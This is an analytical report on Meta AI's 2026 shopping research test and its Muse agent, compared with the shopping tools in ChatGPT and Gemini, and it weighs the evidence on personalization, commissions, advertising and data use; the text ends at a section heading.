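# Meta AI's shopping research tool: the March 2026 test and the evidence on AI shopping advice

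## The March 2026 test and the rival tools in ChatGPT and Gemini

Meta AI is the general-purpose chatbot of Meta Platforms, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. People can use it on its website, in its app and inside those three services. On March 2, 2026, Bloomberg News reported that Meta was testing a shopping feature on the website. A user asks for product suggestions and gets a row of products with prices and a few short reasons. Google and OpenAI had added comparable features to their chatbots, Gemini and ChatGPT, in November 2025. EMARKETER's *Meta tests AI shopping tool in bid to compete with OpenAI* notes that Perplexity, a smaller company with an AI search engine, also relaunched a shopping tool that autumn.

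The Star's *Meta tests AI shopping research tool to rival ChatGPT, Gemini* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's report in full. Only some users in the United States had the feature, which was on the Meta AI website. Bloomberg called the site "the Meta AI web browser", and several later accounts copied the phrase, which wrongly suggests that Meta had built a browser. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Tests AI Shopping Research Tool to Rival ChatGPT, Gemini* keeps the caption of Bloomberg's screenshot, which shows the chatbot "in a web browser on March 2, 2026". Engadget's *Meta starts testing its AI shopping assistant* reports that users with access saw a button marked "Shopping research" inside the text box on desktop computers. OpenAI uses the same name for its ChatGPT feature, which has since caused some confusion.

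The reply came as a carousel, a row of product cards that the user scrolls through sideways. Each card had a picture and a caption with the brand, the website selling the product and the price. Meta AI briefly explained its recommendations in bullet points. It had no checkout, so users had to click a link and buy on the merchant's site.

### What Meta confirmed and what the reporter saw

Meta confirmed the test, but its spokesperson declined to share further details, so the description of the cards and bullet points relies on what Bloomberg's reporter saw on a screen. That is decent evidence for facts this easy to see, and a second outlet examined the feature independently. TestingCatalog's *Meta starts testing AI Shopping features in Meta AI assistant*, an undated article, describes a shopping option that appeared to US visitors in recent versions of the website. A shopping prompt triggered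 a product search, progress messages appeared while the model worked, and a carousel followed. Clicking a card opened a side panel with a description, pictures and what looked like quick-purchase options, although the buy button did not yet work.

Notebookcheck took the links to outside shops as a sign that Meta meant the feature for finding products rather than buying them. That may have been true in March, but Meta had apparently already designed the locked button, which complicates that reading.

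Bloomberg also asked the spokesperson whether Meta receives referral commissions, which are payments from a merchant to whoever sent it the buyer, on what the chatbot recommends. The spokesperson did not respond. When Bloomberg asked whether Meta AI favors brands that already advertise on Facebook or Instagram, the spokesperson declined to comment. Neither is an admission. MediaPost's *Meta Tests Shopping Recommendations In Chatbot Browser* said that Meta had not yet revealed a "commission breakdown", which assumes that Meta receives commissions, though nobody had established this.

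When Bloomberg's reporter asked Meta AI to find puffer jackets, it offered women's puffers and referred to the reporter's location, New York. Bloomberg concluded from its testing that Meta AI adjusts its recommendations, "when applicable", using the location Meta already has for the user and a guess at the user's gender based on their name.

The reporter's test shows that Meta AI had a location for at least one user and mentioned it unprompted in a shopping reply. The claim about gender is harder to establish from one request on one account. Bloomberg did not describe how its reporter traced the women's jackets to a name. The same result could have come from a gender setting in a linked account, from earlier activity on Meta's services, or from no inference at all, since a search for puffer jackets might return women's styles for everyone. A better test would send the same request from accounts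 that differ only in the name, and repeat it many times because chatbots rarely answer the same question the same way twice. Researchers call this kind of study an audit, meaning that they put questions to a working product from outside and record the answers.

The test also does not show how location affected the reply. Location might have changed the products, their order, or only the wording, since a reply can mention New York and still show the same jackets that a user in Miami would have seen.

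Other outlets blurred most of these details within days. MediaPost attributed the personalization finding to "a Meta spokesperson" and widened it to any information the chatbot has collected about the user's identity. The finding came from Bloomberg's own test, and the spokesperson had said nothing about how recommendations work, so MediaPost presented a reporter's inference as an admission by Meta. EMARKETER stated the tailoring as fact, without attribution. Engadget wrote that the jackets came from shops that ship to New York and that the selection was based on the tester's profile. Neither reprint of Bloomberg's text mentions shipping, and a profile is not the same as a guess based on a name. *Meta Tests AI Shopping Feature in Chatbot for US Users* (Ticong, 2026) reported the finding correctly and credited it to Bloomberg.

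Ticong also connected the jackets to a change Meta outlined in 2025, when it said it would begin using people's conversations with its AI to personalize what they see across its apps. The connection is reasonable, but information flowed the other way in the jacket test, where what Meta knew about a person affected what the chatbot showed.

### From a question to a carousel

Any shopping research tool has to turn a shopper's request into a handful of products. This takes roughly seven steps, though a real system may merge some of them or repeat them several times.

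The system first has to recognize that the user wants to buy something and identify the type of product and any conditions, such as a price limit, a color or a size. A request for "puffer jackets" gives little beyond the product type, so a system can ask for more detail, guess or show a broad mix.

Then it gathers candidates, the products it will consider showing. It might query a database of listings that merchants supply, search the web and read shops' pages, or do both. This step gets little attention given how much it decides, since even the best jacket can't appear in the carousel if it was never a candidate. Sometimes the shop controls which of its products become candidates. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) describes how Walmart decides which of its products a later Meta agent can choose from.

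Filtering removes products that fail a firm requirement, such as a jacket that costs too much or is sold out in the right size. Ranking puts the rest in order, and a company has a great deal of freedom in how it does this. It can weigh how well a product matches the request, what reviewers thought, how many people click on it, or how much somebody will pay for the sale. Since people look at only a few cards, ranking a product thirtieth has almost the same effect as removing it.

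Personalization is usually treated as the next step, but it can happen at almost any stage. The system might rewrite "puffer jackets" as "women's puffer jackets" before it searches. It might filter out shops that don't deliver to the user's city, or rank brands the user has liked before higher. Or it might mention the user's city in the text without changing the products. These can all look the same from outside, which is another reason to be careful with the New York example.

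After that, a language model writes the reasons. These deserve some suspicion in general. If a system picks products by score and then asks a model to explain the picks, the bullet points may accurately describe a product's merits without giving the reason it was picked. For example, a jacket might rank first because its seller pays more, while the explanation correctly says that it has a warm lining.

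The last step is the link to the merchant, which can include a tag that lets the shop see where the buyer came from. Referral commissions normally work through such tags.

For Meta's test, outsiders could see the two ends of this process and very little of the middle:

| Step | What outsiders knew about Meta AI in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Read the request | A prompt with a shopping purpose started a product search, as TestingCatalog saw |
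| Gather candidates | Undisclosed |
| Filter | Undisclosed |
| Rank | Undisclosed; Meta would not comment on priority for advertisers |
| Personalize | Bloomberg saw signs of location and gender in one test; method undisclosed |
| Write reasons | Visible as bullet points; their basis undisclosed |
| Link out | Visible; Meta did not answer the question about commissions |

Bloomberg offered one clue about which products the tool could choose from. On an earnings call in January, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had promised shopping tools that would find products from "the businesses in our catalog". Meta uses "catalog" to mean the set of product listings that a business uploads for its shop and its ads on Meta's services. Nobody outside Meta could tell whether the test drew on catalogs. If it did, advertisers could dominate the carousel even if the ranking ignored advertising completely,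 because businesses that advertise on Facebook have a stronger reason to have uploaded their products than businesses that don't. A denial that Meta AI "prioritizes" advertisers would not rule this out.

TestingCatalog found that Meta was sending some Meta AI search queries through Google's Gemini 3 models. The article does not establish whether these included shopping questions. If they did, Meta was using Google's models to test a shopping tool that competes with Gemini's.

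### OpenAI's shopping research

OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), the launch announcement of November 24, gives far more detail than Meta ever gave about its test. OpenAI offered the feature on phones and the web to logged-in users on the free plan and three paid plans, and allowed nearly unlimited use through the holidays. Users could pick it from a menu, or ask a shopping question and accept ChatGPT's suggestion to start.

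The tool first asks about the budget, who the item is for and which features matter. If the user has switched memory on, it also draws on ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, so a known interest in gaming can affect which laptops it suggests. It then spends a few minutes searching the web for prices, availability, reviews, specifications and pictures. It shows products while it works, and the user can mark each one "Not interested" or "More like this", which changes what it looks for next. Finally, it produces a buyer's guide with the top products, their main differences and the tradeoffs.

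OpenAI meant the tool for detailed decisions and said it was strong in electronics, beauty, home and garden, kitchen appliances and sports equipment. It recommended an ordinary ChatGPT reply for checking a price or confirming a single feature. Subscribers to Pro, the most expensive of those plans, could also receive unrequested guides through a feature that makes suggestions based on past conversations. For example, someone who had been chatting about electric bicycles might get a guide to accessories.

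OpenAI's tool asks who the item is for, while Meta's tool, if Bloomberg read the jacket test correctly, guessed from the user's name. Guessing is faster, but it goes wrong when people shop for somebody else or have a name that misleads the system, and a shopper who sees only women's jackets may not realize that the tool guessed. OpenAI's use of memory carries some of the same risk, since a remembered interest in gaming is no help if the laptop is for the user's mother, but a direct question lets the user correct a wrong assumption.

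The tool runs on a version of GPT-5 mini, one of the smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-5 generation. OpenAI trained this version specifically for shopping by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. The company wanted a model that reads trusted sites, cites reliable sources, combines information from many of them, and can adjust when the user adds a condition halfway through.

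To test the shopping model, OpenAI wrote a set of difficult product searches with many constraints and calculated what it calls product accuracy, the percentage of products in a response that meet the user's requirements. If a shopper wants a gaming laptop under $1,000 with a screen larger than 15 inches, and four of the five laptops in the guide qualify but the fifth costs $1,050, product accuracy is 80 percent. The measure is sensible but fairly narrow, because the score drops when a listed product fails the requirements but not when the guide leaves out a better laptop. OpenAI reported that the shopping model was better than its other models at citing product details correctly, but warned that it could still get prices and availability wrong.

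OpenAI said more than Meta about money. It described the results as "organic", meaning that nobody has paid to place them, and said they are based on publicly available retail sites. It also said that the tool reads product pages directly and avoids spammy ones, and promised never to share a user's chats with retailers. These are the company's own claims, with no outside check. The announcement does not address whether OpenAI earns anything, such as a commission, when a shopper clicks through and buys.

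Organic results can still favor some shops over others. OpenAI invited merchants who wanted to make sure the tool could include them to go through an allowlisting process, which in effect lets OpenAI's software into their sites. A shop that blocks such software, or has never heard of the process, may be left out even if no one has paid for placement.

At launch, ChatGPT's shopping research sent people to the retailer's site to buy, much as Meta's test did. EMARKETER cited Instant Checkout, which OpenAI had launched in late September 2025 to let people complete purchases inside ChatGPT, as part of Meta's competition. But at that point OpenAI mentioned Instant Checkout only as a future addition to shopping research.

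### Shopping in Gemini

Google announced several AI shopping features on November 13, 2025, eleven days before OpenAI announced its tool, in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025). News coverage tends to credit all of these features to Gemini, which makes them easy to confuse. Vidhya Srinivasan runs both advertising and commerce at Google.

Google's AI assistant app, Gemini, added product listings, comparison tables, prices from across the web and places to buy. From that day, every Gemini user in the United States could get them by asking a shopping question, without pressing a special button.

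Google Search had the more ambitious features. AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, adapts the format of its answers to the question, showing pictures to someone who wants cozy sweaters in autumn colors and a side-by-side table to someone choosing between moisturizers. Search could also phone nearby shops with an automated voice to ask whether they had an item in stock and what it cost. Its agentic checkout used an AI agent, a system that takes actions for a user, such as visiting a website or placing an order. The user specifies an item, size, color and price. When the price drops far enough, Google offers to buy the item on the merchant's site through Google Pay, and goes ahead only after the user confirms the purchase and the delivery details. Wayfair, Chewy, Quince and some Shopify merchants were the first to take part. EMARKETER was therefore comparing Meta's chatbot with Google's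 search engine when it set Google's agentic checkout beside Meta's test.

The Gemini app and AI Mode both draw candidate products from the Shopping Graph, a Google database that then held more than 50 billion product listings. Google updated 2 billion of them every hour, which Srinivasan presented as a reason to trust that the information is fresh. That is about 4 percent of the total, and Srinivasan didn't say how often Google refreshes the rest.

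The two rivals solved the candidate problem in opposite ways. OpenAI had no comparable store of listings to publicize, so it trained a model to go out and read shops' pages, which takes minutes. Google already had the listings and could consult them at once. Meta's test used OpenAI's name for the feature, but what people saw of it looks more like Google's, with a product search followed by a row of cards. None of the reports mention questions back to the user or a long guide. Like Google, Meta also has a store of merchants' listings, which it calls catalogs. The similarity to Google's design is inferred from appearances, and the progress messages TestingCatalog reported would fit either design.

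Srinivasan's November 2025 announcement for Google does not mention whether merchants can pay to have Gemini show their products. Meta told shoppers about as little on this question in March 2026.

In January 2026 Google introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared technical standard that lets AI agents and retailers' systems interact. Google developed it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and planned to use it "soon" for a checkout on product listings in AI Mode and the Gemini app. The Keyword's *Google rolls out UCP-powered checkout inside AI Mode and Gemini* reported that this checkout had begun to reach American shoppers, first for purchases from Etsy and Wayfair. The article is undated, so it is unclear whether Gemini users could already pay inside the chat when Bloomberg tried Meta's tool.

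### Advertising and checkout since then

ChatGPT had carried ads for three weeks when Bloomberg's report came out. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) dates their start to February 9, for logged-in adults in the United States on the free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan. Other plans stayed ad-free. OpenAI promised to label every ad as sponsored, keep it visually separate from the answer, and never let ads influence what ChatGPT recommends. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked an ad but do not see anyone's chats. OpenAI does not show ads to users it believes are under 18 or alongside topics such as health and politics.

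In February, OpenAI chose the ads by matching them with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier reactions to ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for meal kits. If several advertisers fitted, the most relevant came first. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that by late August most campaigns used bidding, with advertisers paying for clicks or aiming for a particular outcome such as a sale. In October, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) described a system in which a custom language model works out what a user wants over several turns of conversation, runs auctions and places the ads. Money now helps to decide which ad appears, but OpenAI maintains that it has no effect on the answer next to the ad.

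The August announcement put ChatGPT's advertising at $1 billion a year, going by its current pace, in more than 40 countries. With over a billion people using ChatGPT every week, that comes to about a dollar per user per year at most, which is small change for an advertising business and suggests how much room OpenAI sees for growth. Several of the newer formats lean toward shopping:

- a single sponsored placement that holds several advertisers at once, which OpenAI was testing according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*, and which gives advertisers more chances to reach people during product research
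- Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad start talking to an agent that the business sponsors, in OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September
- a more visual kind of ad, in OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), from October

A person on the free plan who asks ChatGPT about jackets may now see two groups of products, one that OpenAI calls organic and one that advertisers have paid for. The two groups also now draw on more similar data. In September, *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (Southern, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was taking more of its product picks from sources with product feeds, the structured files of listings that merchants supply. OpenAI also offers product feeds to advertisers. Using a feed does not make a result an ad, and a merchant's own file may well have more accurate prices than a model's quick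 reading of a web page. But relying on feeds is quite different from what OpenAI described in November 2025, a tool that reads retail sites directly, and it brings ChatGPT closer to the way Google has always worked.

OpenAI has wavered over whether to handle checkout itself. In November 2026 it was steering its business tools toward helping people discover companies and products, after giving up a checkout initiative, presumably Instant Checkout, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026). The new tools include profiles that verified firms manage themselves and Business Agents that answer shoppers' questions on a company's behalf, which Moore covered the same day in *ChatGPT is adding verified 'Business Agents' to help you shop more effectively* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI announced a wallet in *Introducing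 ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). It lets OpenAI's agents pay on other companies' websites once the user approves, without seeing the card details. For now, only Pro subscribers in the United States can use it. OpenAI now seems to prefer helping users pay on sellers' own websites to running the checkout itself.

Google has continued to build its checkout tools. Gupta (2026), in *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates*, announced additions to the protocol on March 19, along with an easier way for retailers to join. At its developer conference that spring, Google presented a shopping cart that lets people add products from different merchants while they search, chat with Gemini, watch YouTube or read their email (*Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop*, 2026). The database of product listings behind the cart had grown to more than 60 billion. Google's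 *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* describes payment from that cart through Google Pay.

Google's AI answers also carry ads, at least in Search. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports on a count of ads across five shopping categories in ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. The count did not include the Gemini app, the product closest to Meta AI, so it doesn't show whether that app carries ads.

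Meta has moved well beyond showing a row of links. In September, Sataua (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that the company's agent, Muse, can browse for products, pick one and pay for it.

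## What Meta has said and released

On an earnings call on January 28, 2026, about five weeks before Bloomberg found a Meta shopping tool, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that new agentic tools would let people find just the right products "from the businesses in our catalogue" (Meta, *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, official transcript, 2026). He compared them with Meta's ads, which find people who might want a given product, whereas the new tools would find products for a given person.

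A company that makes trail-running shoes might pay Meta to show its latest pair to runners, and Meta's systems identify them. With a shopping tool, a runner describes the shoe they need and the system searches product listings for it. Both tasks depend on a large collection of listings and some knowledge of what people like. Meta already had these, so shopping tools are, in theory, a natural extension of its ad business.

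The reversal is only partial, because Meta's ad system also has to work from the person's side. Every time somebody scrolls through Instagram, it must pick which of many competing ads to show. In July, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, used the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) to describe a newer version that uses language models to predict "the best ad for each person". The larger change is in what people expect. They know that a shoe company paid for the ad they see, but when they ask a chatbot which shoes to buy, they want advice and will probably assume that the first pair in the row is there because it suits them.

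Executives also said in January that they wanted Meta AI to become more personal. Zuckerberg talked about AI that understands people's history, interests and relationships. Li reported that personalized replies had increased engagement in early tests, and she expected significant progress on personalization during 2026. So if Meta AI did tailor its jacket suggestions to Bloomberg's reporter, that fit a plan Meta had already announced. Li's evidence was about engagement, though, and people can spend more time with a shopping tool without making better purchases.

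### Shopping mode

Engadget noted at the time of the March test that Meta had given no timeline for a wider release. A shopping feature reached the public about five weeks later. Meta announced a new language model and a shopping mode for Meta AI in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), published on April 8. Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research group Meta had set up the year before. The new features began to roll out in the United States, in the Meta AI app and on the website.

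According to Meta, shopping mode helps people decide what to wear, how to style a room or what to buy for someone they know. It draws on styling ideas and brands' posts from across Meta's apps, and shows ideas from the communities and creators the user already follows. The same release let people scan a product and ask how it compares with alternatives.

This is rather different from what Zuckerberg described in January. A catalog lists products with prices and links, but a lamp in a creator's video of a living room may not be on sale anywhere. To turn the video into a recommendation, a system has to identify the lamp, or something like it, and match it with a listing. Meta's announcement does not explain how shopping mode does this, or how much a creator's enthusiasm counts compared with price or reviews. People follow creators for many reasons, so a popular creator may not have good taste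 in products.

Meta described Muse Spark as a general model that powers its whole assistant, including shopping. Retail Brew's *Meta introduces new shopping upgrades under AI model Muse Spark* (2026) referred to Meta's "new shopping model", which could suggest a model trained specially for shopping, like the one OpenAI built.

The announcement does not mention the March test, and it is unclear whether shopping mode is the same tool under a new name. Both appeared on the Meta AI website for users in the United States within a few weeks of each other, but none of the March reports mention creators' posts, which were the main attraction in April. Zuckerberg told analysts on April 29 that before Muse Spark, Meta had been building prototypes on its own older models or on other companies' models (Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026)). That fits TestingCatalog's finding that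 Meta AI was sending some queries to Google's Gemini 3. The March test may have been one of these prototypes, which Meta later rebuilt on its own model, but this is a guess.

On May 12, Meta updated the same post to announce two additions to shopping mode. People could ask it to search nearby Facebook Marketplace listings alongside options from across the internet. New and used items appeared together, with a map, and users could filter them by price, style or distance. People could also type the @ sign and the name of a brand or creator to browse that account's public posts and scroll through products in a grid.

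In its May update, Meta partly explained where the candidates come from, which was an open question in March. If "across the internet" means what it appears to mean, shopping mode isn't limited to businesses that have uploaded a catalog to Meta, and a shop with no presence on Facebook could appear. Meta did not specify which websites shopping mode searches, or how it chooses between a used jacket two miles away and a new one from a shop. Meta has some interest in that choice, because a Marketplace listing keeps the shopper on Facebook and a link to a shop sends them elsewhere.

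Browsing with the @ sign raises fewer of these worries because the shopper has already picked the brand, which leaves Meta less influence over what they see. The order of products in the grid still matters if a brand sells hundreds of jackets.

### Muse, the agent

Meta uses the name Muse for several products. Muse Spark is a language model, and Meta also has models called Muse Image and Muse Video. The product called just Muse is a separate personal agent that runs on Muse Spark, and people can use it in its own app, on the web or through WhatsApp. Besides shopping, it handles many other tasks, such as email and travel bookings.

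Muse appears to have launched on September 8, although *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press report, put the launch in August, apparently in error. Zuckerberg told analysts on July 29 that Meta had not yet shipped a personal agent, which leaves August possible. But SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), published on September 8, reported that the app was launching "today", and PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* (2026) found the same date on a safety document that Meta published with the announcement. When Zuckerberg reported the number of Muse accounts on October 21, he said that people had set them up in a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026), which also points to early September.

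Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that works on its own computer in Meta's cloud, a virtual machine with a web browser. The user gives it a task in a chat. Muse can then open websites, fill in forms and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It also makes unprompted suggestions. In one of Meta's examples, it turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list.

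A separate program called Sentinel runs on the same machine and stands between Muse and the internet. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explained. Meta also keeps a full record of the agent's past and planned actions, which the user can read.

GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Meta requires the user to approve each purchase, even at a shop the user has already connected and with a payment method on file. Someone can therefore ask for a gift, close the app and let Muse compare options for an hour, but the task stops at the checkout until the user approves the purchase. Connecting a shop and letting Muse read email are separate permissions.

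Once the user approves, Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet made by the payments company Stripe. Link creates a single-use card number so the shop doesn't get the user's real one, and Meta says Muse can't see the real number either. Link also adds some protection on eligible purchases, including against loss, damage and later price drops.

Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has already authorized them. Meta still requires approval for purchases, which seems right, since buying an unwanted sofa is hard to undo. But approval mainly protects people from buying something they don't want. It helps much less when someone wants a jacket but can't tell why Muse picked this one, because approving or rejecting one product doesn't show them what Muse passed over.

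### Which shops Muse can buy from

Meta said at launch that Link would let people buy safely across the internet. It also promised that Muse would soon support Shop Pay, the checkout service of Shopify, whose software runs many independent online stores. Shop Pay would make it easier to buy from those stores, but a payment method alone doesn't determine which stores Muse searches.

Shops also have to give the agent access, and some don't want to. Amazon has blocked Muse, so a shopper who relies on the agent may miss whatever Amazon sells more cheaply. The restaurant-booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, as Axios reported. Companies like these have a reason to resist, since a shopper who sends an agent never sees the rest of the store. Walmart connected its store to Muse in November, but it decides which of its products the agent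 can choose from, as Manic described.

Muse started in the United States, and by October Zuckerberg's count of accounts included Canada. It reached Britain on November 24. Politico's *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK* (Clifton, 2026) called it the first AI agent that a Big Tech company had launched there. Fourteen British retail and travel companies signed up as partners, according to Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026). They include Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's, Ocado Retail, Currys, Argos, ASOS, JD Sports and the airline easyJet.

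What partners get from their agreements matters to shoppers. Business Quarter describes a new channel in which people can discover products, compare offers and complete purchases. That could mean only that a partner's website works properly with the agent, or it could mean that Muse looks at partners first or that one side pays the other. A list of partners doesn't show whether Muse is more likely to suggest a kettle from Argos than the same kettle from a shop with no agreement.

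Meta revised Muse's terms of use before the British launch, in talks with the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition and consumer law in Britain, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). The word "required" in that title suggests an order, but the article's own headline mentions only talks. The regulator has not explained which clauses changed, so it is unclear whether any of them concern recommendations or payments from shops. Meta also made a voluntary commitment to the data protection regulator about monitoring.

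### What Meta has said about money

Meta, which makes the shopping tools, earns nearly all its revenue from businesses that advertise what they sell. Advertising brought in $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or about 98 percent. In January, Zuckerberg said he expected ads to remain by far the most important driver of growth for the next couple of years.

Meta executives have mentioned several ways to earn money from AI products, but not always for the same product. The table lists their main remarks from 2026. The last comes from Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), a Chinese report on Meta's third-quarter call.

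| Date | Who spoke | Product | Ways to earn money |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 28 | Zuckerberg | Meta AI | Subscriptions and advertising, once the product is large enough |
| April 29 | Li | A personal agent, not yet released | "Commission structures or a premium offering" |
| July 29 | Zuckerberg | Apparently agents for businesses | Subscriptions, charges by volume and payment for results |
| September 8 | Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer | Muse | Two paid plans; no ads; other revenue from commerce under study |
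| October 21 | Zuckerberg | Muse | Large profits possible within several years; no method given |

Li's remark on commissions comes closest to addressing Bloomberg's question about referrals. She said "you can imagine" such structures, and she was talking about an agent Meta had not launched, so Meta was probably not already collecting commissions on a large scale. But a small test could easily have included some commission links without anyone mentioning them on an earnings call, so her remark doesn't settle whether the March test did.

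Meta's affiliate partnerships on Facebook let creators tag products from participating retailers in their posts and earn a commission when someone buys. Li told analysts on Meta's April call that the company had extended these partnerships to more test partners in March 2026 and had begun testing something similar on Instagram. She did not connect the program to shopping mode or say whether Meta takes a share.

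The program could affect shopping mode's recommendations because shopping mode draws on creators' posts. A creator might praise a lamp because she earns 10 percent of every sale. If shopping mode then shows her idea to someone who asked about living rooms, the shopper gets a recommendation motivated by a commission, even if Meta receives nothing and its ranking ignores money. A label on the original post would help only if it also appeared in the chatbot's answer. Meta promised in April to credit creators when it includes their posts in answers, but naming the creator doesn't disclose who paid for the post.

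On a call in July, Zuckerberg laid out how Meta would "monetize these", but it is less clear which products he meant. He expected more of them to work like Meta's ads, with businesses paying only when Meta achieves results for them. He most likely meant business agents, which answer customers' questions and recommend products on a company's behalf, because he had just described them and later repeated the idea for them specifically.

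Even so, the plan could affect shoppers by giving Meta a conflict of interest. In April, Li hoped that agents for people and agents for businesses would eventually deal with each other on Meta's platform. If a shopper's Muse asks a shop's Meta agent about jackets, and Meta earns money when the shop makes a sale, then Meta is working for both sides. Estate agents and stockbrokers have long faced such conflicts and usually handle them through disclosure. In its remarks on business agents, Meta has not said how it would handle one.

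For now, Muse's declared income comes from subscriptions. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists two plans, Power at $20 a month and Maximum at $100. Wang told Axios that subscriptions help cover the computing costs of heavy users, and that the vast majority of people should manage with the free version. According to Eastmoney, Zuckerberg plans to make Muse use computing power ten times more efficiently within a year, which would make free users cheaper to serve. Meta would still have many users who pay nothing and buy things through the agent, and a commission is an obvious way to earn money from them.

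Axios also reported that Muse has no advertising. Meta does not mention this in its launch announcement, and neither source includes a promise to keep ads out in future.

### Conversations, data and ads

Meta treats conversations with its chatbot very differently from conversations with its agent. In October 2025 it announced that, starting that December, it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalize the posts and ads they see on its apps. Someone who chats about hiking, for example, might later see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about certain sensitive subjects, such as health, religion and politics, to choose ads. Ticong connected the December change with Bloomberg's jackets.

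For shopping, the policy may matter more than commissions. A person who asks for a waterproof puffer jacket under $150 has told Meta what they want, what they will pay and that they are about to buy it, which is very useful to advertisers. Meta can profit from the question by showing better-targeted jacket ads on Instagram the next day. It could therefore have a strong financial reason to offer shopping mode even if nobody pays to appear in it and every product in the carousel is there on merit.

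Meta says that Muse, unlike Meta AI, does not share people's conversations or the data in their virtual machines with Meta's ad systems. Constantin (2026) also highlighted this promise in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. People can use both products in WhatsApp, so the same question about jackets could inform ads if they ask Meta AI but not if they ask Muse. Few users seem likely to keep track of the difference.

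The promise covers advertising but not training. By default, Meta can use people's interactions with Muse to train its models, though they can opt out. The promise also covers only what Muse passes on, and many online shops report sales to Meta themselves to measure how well their ads work. The launch announcement does not address what happens when a shop reports a sale that Muse made. If Meta can match the sale to a person, it could learn about the jacket anyway.

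Meta said in September that a more private version of Muse would arrive later in the year. It would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". This implies that Meta can access the data in the current version, and that the promise about ads depends on Meta's own rules and software rather than on encryption. Zuckerberg announced in July that WhatsApp and the Meta AI app had an incognito mode for conversations that Meta cannot see, but he did not say whether shopping mode works in it.

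### Bloomberg's questions since March

Meta left two questions open in March, and neither has a clear public answer. The first, from Bloomberg, was whether Meta earns referral commissions on what the chatbot recommends. Li has since described commissions as a possibility for the agent, and Wang has confirmed that Meta is looking at revenue from commerce, but both were talking about the future and about a different product. The second was whether Meta AI favors brands that advertise on Facebook or Instagram, which Meta's launch announcements don't mention.

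Some of the other questions now have partial answers. Meta has named several sources that shopping mode draws on, including creators' posts, Marketplace and the wider internet. Li's remarks in January confirm that Meta wanted Meta AI to tailor its replies to each person, but not Bloomberg's more specific suspicion that the tool guessed the reporter's gender from a name.

Announcements like these are good evidence about features and dates, because Meta decides when its products launch and users would soon notice if shopping mode had no map or if Muse bought things without asking. But features described as "coming soon" can take a long time to launch, and Meta opens its earnings calls with a reminder that actual results may differ from its forecasts.

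Meta's statements are much weaker evidence about how good the advice is. On the April call, Zuckerberg said that Muse Spark had made Meta AI a world-class assistant that leads in several areas, including shopping, but he gave no measure of this. OpenAI at least published a definition of product accuracy along with its own results, whereas Li cited a rise of more than 10 percent in Meta AI sessions per user. People might come back more often because the recommendations are excellent, or because an earlier recommendation was poor and they had to search again.

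It is even harder to tell from Meta's statements whether the advice is neutral. Even if Meta truthfully denied giving advertisers priority, they might still have an advantage from uploading more listings, and now also from paying creators or signing up as partners. Meta may not know how large that advantage is unless it has measured it. An outsider can get some idea by giving the agent the same shopping task many times and recording which products it picks.

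## Outside observation of how Meta's agent picks products

The most detailed outside evidence on how Muse chooses products comes from Profound, a company that sells software for tracking how AI agents treat brands. Profound says it obtained Muse's shopping instructions on September 25, 2026, about two and a half weeks after the agent launched. It also ran a small study comparing the products Muse found with the ones it showed. The instructions and the study cover only the agent, and Meta may have built the March test and shopping mode quite differently.

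Profound gave the text of the instructions to the publication State of Brand, which published an analysis on October 8. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes the rules based on that analysis. Profound has a commercial interest in the story. Fortune reported in February that it had raised $96 million to help brands stay visible as AI threatens search, and a brand manager who hears that Muse follows hidden rules is more likely to become a customer. State of Brand disclosed this interest, and it is no reason to think Profound made the rules up. But Profound is the only source for the text, and it warns that the file may have changed since September.

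### The instruction file

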